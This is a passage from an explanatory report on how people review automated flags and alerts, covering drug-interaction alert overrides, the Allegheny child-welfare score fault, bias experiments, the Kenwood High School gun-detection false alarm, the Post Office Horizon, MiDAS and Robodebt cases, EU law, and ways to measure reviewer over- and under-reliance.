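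Lowering a tool's threshold can therefore mean that reviewers deal with fewer real problems. Suppose a high threshold flags 60 of 100 real problems and reviewers act on 90% of the flags, so they deal with 54 of the problems. A lower threshold flags 90 of the problems, but if the extra false alarms lead reviewers to act on only half of all flags, they deal with 45.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. This meaning of reliance is narrower than the one in "over-reliance", which covers accepting any wrong output.

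One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance (acting on an alarm) and missed problems to reduce reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner has a reason to ignore the alarm, but no reason to worry when it is quiet. An owner whose detector once failed to detect a fire has a reason to check the kitchen at night, but should still take the alarm seriously.

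Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in 2007 with 32 students, who did a tracking task while monitoring a system for failures with an automated aid. An aid that tended to miss failures appeared to affect only reliance, while one that tended to raise false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. One possible reason is that false alarms do more damage to a tool's general reputation, because they interrupt people and are easy to notice, whereas misses can pass unseen.

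Lower reliance should reduce omission errors, because people who don't assume that no flag means no problem keep checking for themselves. But that checking takes attention away from their other work, and saving attention is usually the reason for having the tool.

### How often doctors override alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of the alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

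That second range, the share of overrides that were inappropriate, matters more for patients. At the average rate, clinicians would override about 798 of every 1,000 alerts. They would wrongly dismiss about 26 alerts if 3.2% of those overrides were inappropriate, and about 718 if 90% were. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. The reasons clinicians typed in help little, since the most common were phrases such as "Will monitor".

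An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at one specialist hospital led to a prescription being intercepted.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
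| All levels | 123,914 | 33.0% |

The overall figure of 33% doesn't describe any of the three levels. The results also don't show that doctors paid close attention to the mandatory alerts, because they may have had little choice about how to respond.

### Why a high override rate can be correct

An override rate doesn't show whether doctors dismiss the right alerts. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 100 matter, and both override 90% of them. Doctors at the first clinic act on exactly the 100 that matter, which is ideal. Doctors at the second act on 100 chosen at random, so they miss about 90 of the alerts that matter, which is dangerous.

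Telling such clinics apart requires judging the individual overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that evaluators considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Careless judging is unlikely to explain such wide ranges, since evaluators within a study mostly agreed with each other, but the studies covered different alerts and hospitals.

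*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. The practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, and doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate. But more than a quarter of the 158 inappropriate overrides put patients at greater risk of low blood pressure, including sharp drops in blood pressure.

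Some alerts appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that reminds hospital staff to verify a newly admitted patient's home medicines, but that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. The doctor was right to dismiss it, so the hospital needed to repair the alert rather than retrain the doctor.

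An alert can also change a patient's care even when the software records an override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may dismiss an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. In the study's survey, 88.4% of respondents rated the system moderately to very useful, despite high override rates.

Many hospitals blame overrides on "alert fatigue", in which too many irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss them all. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that the override rate alone cannot establish this. If fatigue were the cause, doctors should override all types of alert at similar rates. In one study they cite, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Doctors may have underestimated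 these alerts, perhaps because they were poorly designed. If so, showing fewer of them might do little good and could remove true warnings, whereas making their severity clearer might help. Only three of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Doctors who override an alert often have information about the patient that the software lacks. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how much such information can help when a tool is wrong. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another call. Staff then decided whether to "screen in" the case for investigation. If the score for the risk of entering care was 18 or higher, the tool marked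 the case as a mandatory screen-in, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by using a zero where the records held something else. Many scores were close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

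Staff took the tool into account but did not always follow it. After it arrived, they screened in 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. They screened in 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked so by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Later investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case or provided services for more than half of the screened-in families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that score range.

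When the score was too high, staff noticeably corrected it only at the top of the scale. They still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Some of those families may have warranted a visit anyway. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a decision that differs from it may still be right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to other evidence was important. Staff had heard the call and could open the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not test these explanations because nobody had varied the working conditions. Staff who start after a tool arrives may do less well.

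The result counts against the claim that people simply follow the machine, and so do studies of "algorithm aversion", which have found that people may reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis and cockpits, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of how people will behave. In forecasting, even the best tool is often wrong, so its users see many errors.

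### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials who override only some of a tool's advice may be showing selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype and question it otherwise. This can lead to unfair results even when the tool is even-handed. Suppose a fraud tool wrongly flags 50 people from the majority and 50 from a minority. If officials correct 40 of the mistakes about the majority but only 20 of those about the minority, 10 innocent people from the majority and 30 from the minority remain under suspicion.

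In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the advice again made no significant difference.

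Selective adherence did not appear in a third experiment, with civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence may depend on recent events as well as on the people involved, but the scandal's influence could not be separated from other differences between civil servants and the public.

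Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely, which further widened the gap between Black and white defendants. In Allegheny County, staff did not appear to add to existing disparities by treating the tool's recommendations differently according to race or the poverty of the family's neighbourhood.

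### Identical grades from a colleague or an AI

The experiments in the Netherlands varied who the advice was about. Goulas and colleagues, who labelled the same wrong score as a colleague's or an AI's, also varied whether the score was too low or too high. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work scored 5 out of 10, with a checklist that marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. The work deserved an 8 in the "harsh" version and a 2 in the "lenient" version, so the score was always three points off. The teachers then gave their own grade.

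| Error in the score | Label | Average distance from the fair grade after review |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | Colleague | 1.4 |
| Three points too low | AI | 1.6 |
| Three points too high | Colleague | 1.9 |
| Three points too high | AI | 1.8 |

When the score was too low, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the score came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the score was too high, the label made no significant difference.

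This partly answers the objection that people defer to any advice, whatever its source, because the AI label alone caused the extra deference to harsh scores. But the effect was only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Teachers' grades were still well short of the fair grade when they believed a colleague had made the mistake, so most of the uncorrected error was not caused by the AI label.

Under both labels, teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the original score was too generous. They may have been reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar pattern among judges in Maryland who, for violent offences, were more likely to follow sentencing recommendations that human error had made too light than those that were too severe. The AI label reduced the teachers' preference for leniency.

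The label seemed to matter most to teachers who were younger, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology, although some of these differences could be due to chance. So being familiar with technology did not obviously make people better at correcting it. The problem may be worse in real grading, where no checklist shows the right answer, but teachers who know their students may also look more closely than volunteers grading a single exercise.

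### Can overseers correct a discriminatory AI?

EU law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether it does. The researchers, led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task.

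A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. With either AI, they picked the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's overall grades for the two applicants were two steps apart. Random choice would have produced 50%. Most people would have earned more by always following the AI, so as a group they relied on it too little.

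Yet this weak influence changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations but did not single out the discriminatory ones, so their overrides did not remove the bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

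Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This is weaker evidence of selective adherence than it may seem, because someone who ignored the AI would also agree with it more often if it shared their preferences. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so neither tool reduced the influence of those preferences or gave people an excuse to act on them more.

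In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the tool. They had been told that a tool might discriminate, but not which recommendations to reject or what the employer wanted instead.

People followed a biased AI more readily in a University of Washington experiment than in the European one. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices came to reflect the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade press report. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so little besides race and the AI's advice distinguished them. In the European experiment, applicants also differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave participants other grounds for a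 choice.

### What makes reviewers accept, dismiss or correct selectively

How much independent evidence reviewers had seems to explain much of the difference between these results. Reviewers are most likely to accept an output when they have little evidence to check it against, as with equally qualified candidates or an invented disease, or when rejecting it takes extra work. The hotline staff had the call and the records, and they corrected many wrong scores. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance on average.

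Access to evidence is not always enough. The Greek teachers had the answers in front of them and still left much of the error uncorrected. People must also be willing to change the suggested answer, and they may not be if the change seems too severe.

Reviewers are most likely to dismiss alerts when past alerts have mostly been false or irrelevant and responding interrupts other work. Whether dismissing them is a mistake depends on how well the reviewer can pick out the few that matter. A doctor who knows the patient may correctly override nine alerts in ten, but one who overrides from habit will eventually dismiss a true warning.

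Reviewers can correct selectively only if they have some freedom to override, and selective correction becomes unfair when they base it on a stereotype or a personal preference. The risk is probably greatest where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody has said what justifies an override. To detect unfair correction, an organisation has to compare how often reviewers correct equally wrong outputs about different groups, and errors in different directions, because the total number of overrides doesn't show these differences.

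## Who decides what caused a flag, and who must prove it?

Overriding a wrong flag helps only if the people who could act on the flag learn of the override and have to follow it. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers recognised a false alarm within two minutes, but police still handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to search security-camera images for objects resembling guns. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's staff review detections above a set threshold and forward some to the school system, whose officials decide whether to involve the police.

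On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The software flagged the object in his hand. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, it put the probability of a gun at 90%. Omnilert's staff looked at the image and forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

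- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues the alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the county police department review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because school hours are over, the officer calls the local precinct.
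- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The report to police was more serious than the alert that prompted it. Omnilert had flagged an object that might be a gun, and 19 minutes later officers were looking for a person with a weapon. Nobody had found new evidence in between, and the cancellation, the best evidence available, had not reached the officers.

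The principal checked what the image showed but not whether the alert was still active. She opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to zoom in. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated the case, found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that the principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

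### Fifteen recipients, one office with authority

The inspector general found that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Only the school system's Department of School Safety had authority to validate an alert, which meant notifying the police, or to cancel it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

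A recipient without authority could still start a police response by reporting the alert as a concern. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The police department said its officers had acted on the information they had. But its own facilitator had helped cancel the alert, so the department had information that the officers sent to the school lacked.

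The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Officials said principals had received training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

Training still relies on a worried principal remembering the procedure. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the four students, proposes safeguards for when someone forgets it. Its *Omnilert Litigation* recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers, and requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Requiring the reviewers' agreement could cause a dangerous delay if they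 had cancelled an alert about a real gun. Checking the status is less risky because it should take only seconds and does not stop a dispatcher from sending help.

The record of past alerts also gave the police a reason to check. The inspector general found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the software's detections, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required police notification. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 detections required it. According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that some showed replica weapons or objects worth inspecting.

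### What each party knows and stands to gain

The parties disagreed about why the software had flagged Allen. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting and other features of the image. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand and the way the object reflected light. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. The Banner reported that Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders could not judge for themselves.

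Such disagreements are common because the parties have different information and different interests.

| Role | What they can know | What they may gain from a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Tool vendor | How the software works and how it has failed elsewhere | Blaming a user or unusual conditions protects the product. |
| First reviewer | The flagged image or record, often seen only briefly | Passing on a doubtful flag avoids blame for missing a real threat. |
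| Specialist investigator | Original records, witnesses and test results, given time and access | Finding wrongdoing can justify the investigation. |
| Manager | Procedures, staffing and earlier complaints | Blaming an employee's mistake is cheaper than replacing a system. |
| Court | What the parties disclose, tested by questioning | Judges have little stake in the cause, but presuming that a tool works shortens trials. |
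| Person flagged | What they did and why | Any cause other than misconduct clears them. |

A person with an interest in a diagnosis can still be right about it. Allen had every reason to say he was holding a bag of chips, and he was telling the truth. But independent evidence is most needed where a party has such an interest. For example, an investigator should be slow to accept a vendor's account of a fault that only the vendor can examine.

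Omnilert has conflicting interests. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing the company, alleging that its software failed to detect the gun. If a court may hold a company liable for a missed gun, its staff have a reason to forward doubtful images and leave the decision to the school.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, and The Banner reports that the software analyses objects and does not use race or gender. But such software can still make more mistakes about one group, for example if it recognises objects less well against darker skin. Investigators could test this by comparing false alerts across groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white, which investigators could not answer by testing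 the software.

### How the Post Office mistook software faults for theft

In the Post Office scandal, the same organisation flagged people, investigated the cause and brought many of the prosecutions. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded transactions in British post office branches from 1999. If a branch held less cash than Horizon's total, the system showed a shortfall. This shortfall worked like a flag because it could result from theft, a typing mistake, a customer's fraud or a software fault.

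A fault that came to light in 2015 shows how software could create a shortfall. A sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording an £8,000 cash transfer when the screen appeared to freeze. She pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so its total was £24,000 more than the cash she had. An investigator who looked only at the total would think money was missing, and would have to open the transaction log to find the four identical entries.

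The Post Office usually held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by carelessness or error, but the Post Office applied it as if it covered every unexplained shortfall. Some sub-postmasters paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not balance so that they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office had a lot to lose if Horizon was at fault, because that would have cast doubt on every branch's accounts and on its earlier prosecutions.

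Courts also made sub-postmasters disprove the shortfalls. In 2007, the High Court ruled that Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington and had no lawyer, had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He could not, so he had to pay a shortfall of about £25,000 and legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it just as the Post Office was introducing its Horizon accounting system in branches. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable.

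The presumption that a computer was working correctly saves time in routine cases, because few trials would benefit from an engineer's evidence about, for example, the clock on a car-park camera. In the Horizon cases, however, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known errors, while a sub-postmaster saw little more than the totals on a screen. Without those records, defendants could rarely rebut the presumption. The Post Office could then cite its successful prosecutions as further evidence that Horizon worked.

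The presumption was only part of the problem, because the Post Office also failed in its existing duty as a prosecutor to disclose evidence that might help the defence. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating the shortfalls Horizon reported as undeniable losses. The court quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it and upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's data.

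More than 500 sub-postmasters first proved the fault by bringing a civil case. In December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Overturning convictions one at a time was slow, so in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute. It accepted the risk of clearing some guilty people in order to clear many innocent ones quickly.

Redress for the victims is still incomplete. The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on compensation and the harm to victims, in July 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, which the government last updated in October 2026. In *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, Hyde (2026) describes the claims process as slow and adversarial, and largely blames the Post Office's approach.

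The 2024 law also left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which pursued about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported delays in the department's review of those cases.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and proposed leaving routine material such as text messages and photographs out of any new rule. A rule with that exemption could require proof that complex accounting software is reliable without delaying trials that involve an ordinary photograph.

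### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two benefit systems left the people they flagged to disprove the flag before any court was involved. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced one of them, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with information from employers. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information.

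Claimants had about ten days to reply. Many notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If nobody replied, MiDAS could automatically find fraud. It thus treated a missing reply as evidence of intent, although people may also fail to reply because they have moved house. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

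The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 85% were wrong. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, began operating on a large scale in 2016. The welfare agency compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for periods several years earlier. If the person could not, the agency often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

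This calculation fails for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. By this calculation, the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax record and the claimant's reports are both accurate, so the fault lies in the rule.

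Before Robodebt, officials had commonly asked employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, claimants had to find old payslips themselves, although the agency had the legal power to demand the same information. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2019 it conceded that a debt based only on averaging was not valid. A royal commission in 2023 described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

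Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when evidence is missing. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people for debts, and 200 of them owe money. If each person must disprove the debt, the 200 who owe will be billed. So will 320 of the 800 who owe nothing, if 40% of them have lost their records or never see the notice. If the agency must instead prove each debt from accurate pay records, and can do so for 150 of the 200, it fails to recover 50 real debts but bills nobody wrongly.

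That might justify asking a claimant for a document that only the claimant has. It is much harder to justify when the organisation holds the evidence or can obtain it more easily, as the Post Office and the Australian agency could.

### What EU law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. Under Article 26, the organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

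These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the Act divides responsibility for automation bias sensibly. A developer can warn reviewers about the bias, but the reviewers' employer decides how many cases they handle in an hour. Knowing about the bias may also help little by itself, as the trial with AI-trained doctors suggested.

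The Act might not have covered some of the worst cases. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people, which could exclude Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's accounts. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools for detecting cheating in exams and for assessing eligibility for public benefits, but does not mention gun detection in schools.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own account and contest the decision.

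An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its clients made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose clients almost always act on its flags. It is less likely to apply where reviewers regularly reject flags after checking other evidence.

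Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 generally requires an organisation to prove that misconduct caused a flag. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, address the burden of proof for some injuries and losses. They treat software as a product, and a court can presume that it was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The sub-postmasters faced nearly the opposite presumption, that the computer system was working correctly.

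### Does human oversight protect people or the tool?

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that requiring it anyway can do harm, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe and so legitimises its use. Green would instead make agencies justify using a tool at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the people it flags.

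The Kenwood case supports only part of this argument. The reviewers with authority over the alert judged it correctly in two minutes, so people were able to oversee the tool. But The Banner reported shortly after the incident that both Omnilert and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert argued that the software had detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. On that view, almost any false positive counts as a success if somebody was supposed to check it.

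The Michigan figures are also mixed. The state reviewed 22,589 fraud findings in which a person had some involvement, and 44% were wrong, compared with 85% of those MiDAS made alone. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Even if human involvement explains the whole difference, a process that includes a reviewer and still wrongly accuses someone of fraud in 44% of its findings is unacceptable.

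In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, for example, much public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. The autopilot had disconnected when sensors iced over, and the pilots had to take over suddenly. Automation had also left them with little practice at flying in those conditions.

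Kenwood's principal fits this description in some respects. She was the last school official to handle the alert, and the school system responded mainly with retraining and reminders, although the alert's design had made the cancellation easy to miss. But she had some control, since the procedure told her to contact the central safety office. The design and her departure from the procedure both contributed, so correcting only one would leave part of the cause in place.

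Sub-postmasters are a harsher example, because they were closest to Horizon but nobody had asked them to oversee it or given them the means to inspect it. Senior people can also be blamed. Australia's royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials over Robodebt, but only after years of complaints and litigation, when many claimants had already paid.

Defenders of human review can answer that removing it would leave people worse off. Without the safety office at Kenwood, police might have responded to every alert that Omnilert forwarded, though more than 99% of those alerts did not require police. A human reviewer can also consider an explanation that the designers did not foresee. Appeals let people offer such an explanation and have someone else review a disputed diagnosis, as in the Adelphi case.

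Green's objection is strongest against rules that require a reviewer but don't ensure that the reviewer has the time, evidence and authority to disagree. It is weaker against an independent appeal, although appeals help only the people who make them. If one in ten wrongly flagged people appeals and nine in ten of those appeals succeed, 91% of the wrong flags remain.

Under Robodebt, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals could cancel a debt but could not stop the scheme that had produced it. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings, and decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public. The department could therefore accept defeat in individual cases and keep using the same calculation on everyone else.

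## How is reviewing measured, and what improves it?

Appeals can uncover a wrong flag only if someone contests it. To learn how well its reviewers work, an organisation has to compare their decisions with the right answers, both when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers on 200 cases and is right on 160 of them. A reviewer accepts or rejects each answer.

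| Tool's answer | Cases | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 150 | 10 |
| Wrong | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The under-reliance rate is the share of the tool's right answers that the reviewer rejects, here 10 ÷ 160, or about 6%. The over-reliance rate is the share of the tool's wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, here 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. The reviewer is therefore right on 150 + 16 = 166 cases (83%), compared with 80% for the tool.

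The reviewer agrees with the tool on 174 cases, or 87%, but this rate is a poor measure of the quality of the review. Someone who accepted all 40 wrong answers and 134 of the right ones would have the same agreement rate but be right only 67% of the time. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that agreement does not show whether a person followed the tool or reached the same answer independently.

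Separating the two requires knowing how the reviewer does alone. Suppose this reviewer is right on 85% of the cases without the tool. The tool then makes the reviewer less accurate, even though the reviewer and tool together are more accurate than the tool alone. If the unaided reviewer is right on 138 of the cases the tool gets right and 32 of those it gets wrong, the tool adds 12 correct answers in the first group and removes 16 in the second. The reviewer would have got eight of the 40 cases in the second group wrong without the tool, so the tool caused only 16 of the 24 accepted errors.

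Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound trial, propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the tool together should either beat the tool alone or do no worse than the person alone. The reviewer in the example meets the first standard and fails the second. The first makes sense if the organisation would otherwise let the tool decide, and the second if people would otherwise do the work themselves.

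These measures suit yes-or-no answers better than written ones, because a reviewer might accept a chatbot's diagnosis but reject one of its reasons. For written answers, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the text people keep and whether they open the sources.

### Auditing unflagged cases and planting errors

An organisation that investigates only flagged cases can misjudge a change in its tool. Suppose a tool flags 500 of 10,000 payments and investigators confirm 300 of the flags, a positive predictive value of 60%. The organisation then raises the threshold, and investigators confirm 200 of 250 flags. The tool now seems better because its positive predictive value has risen to 80%, but it finds 100 fewer problems.

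A random audit of unflagged cases can show how many problems the tool misses. If auditors had checked 500 of the 9,500 unflagged payments at the original threshold and found ten problems (2%), they would estimate that the tool missed about 190 in total and that its sensitivity was 300 ÷ 490, or about 61%. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the true sensitivity could be between about 46% and 77%. Auditors should receive flagged and unflagged cases mixed and without labels, since they might otherwise examine the flagged ones more closely.

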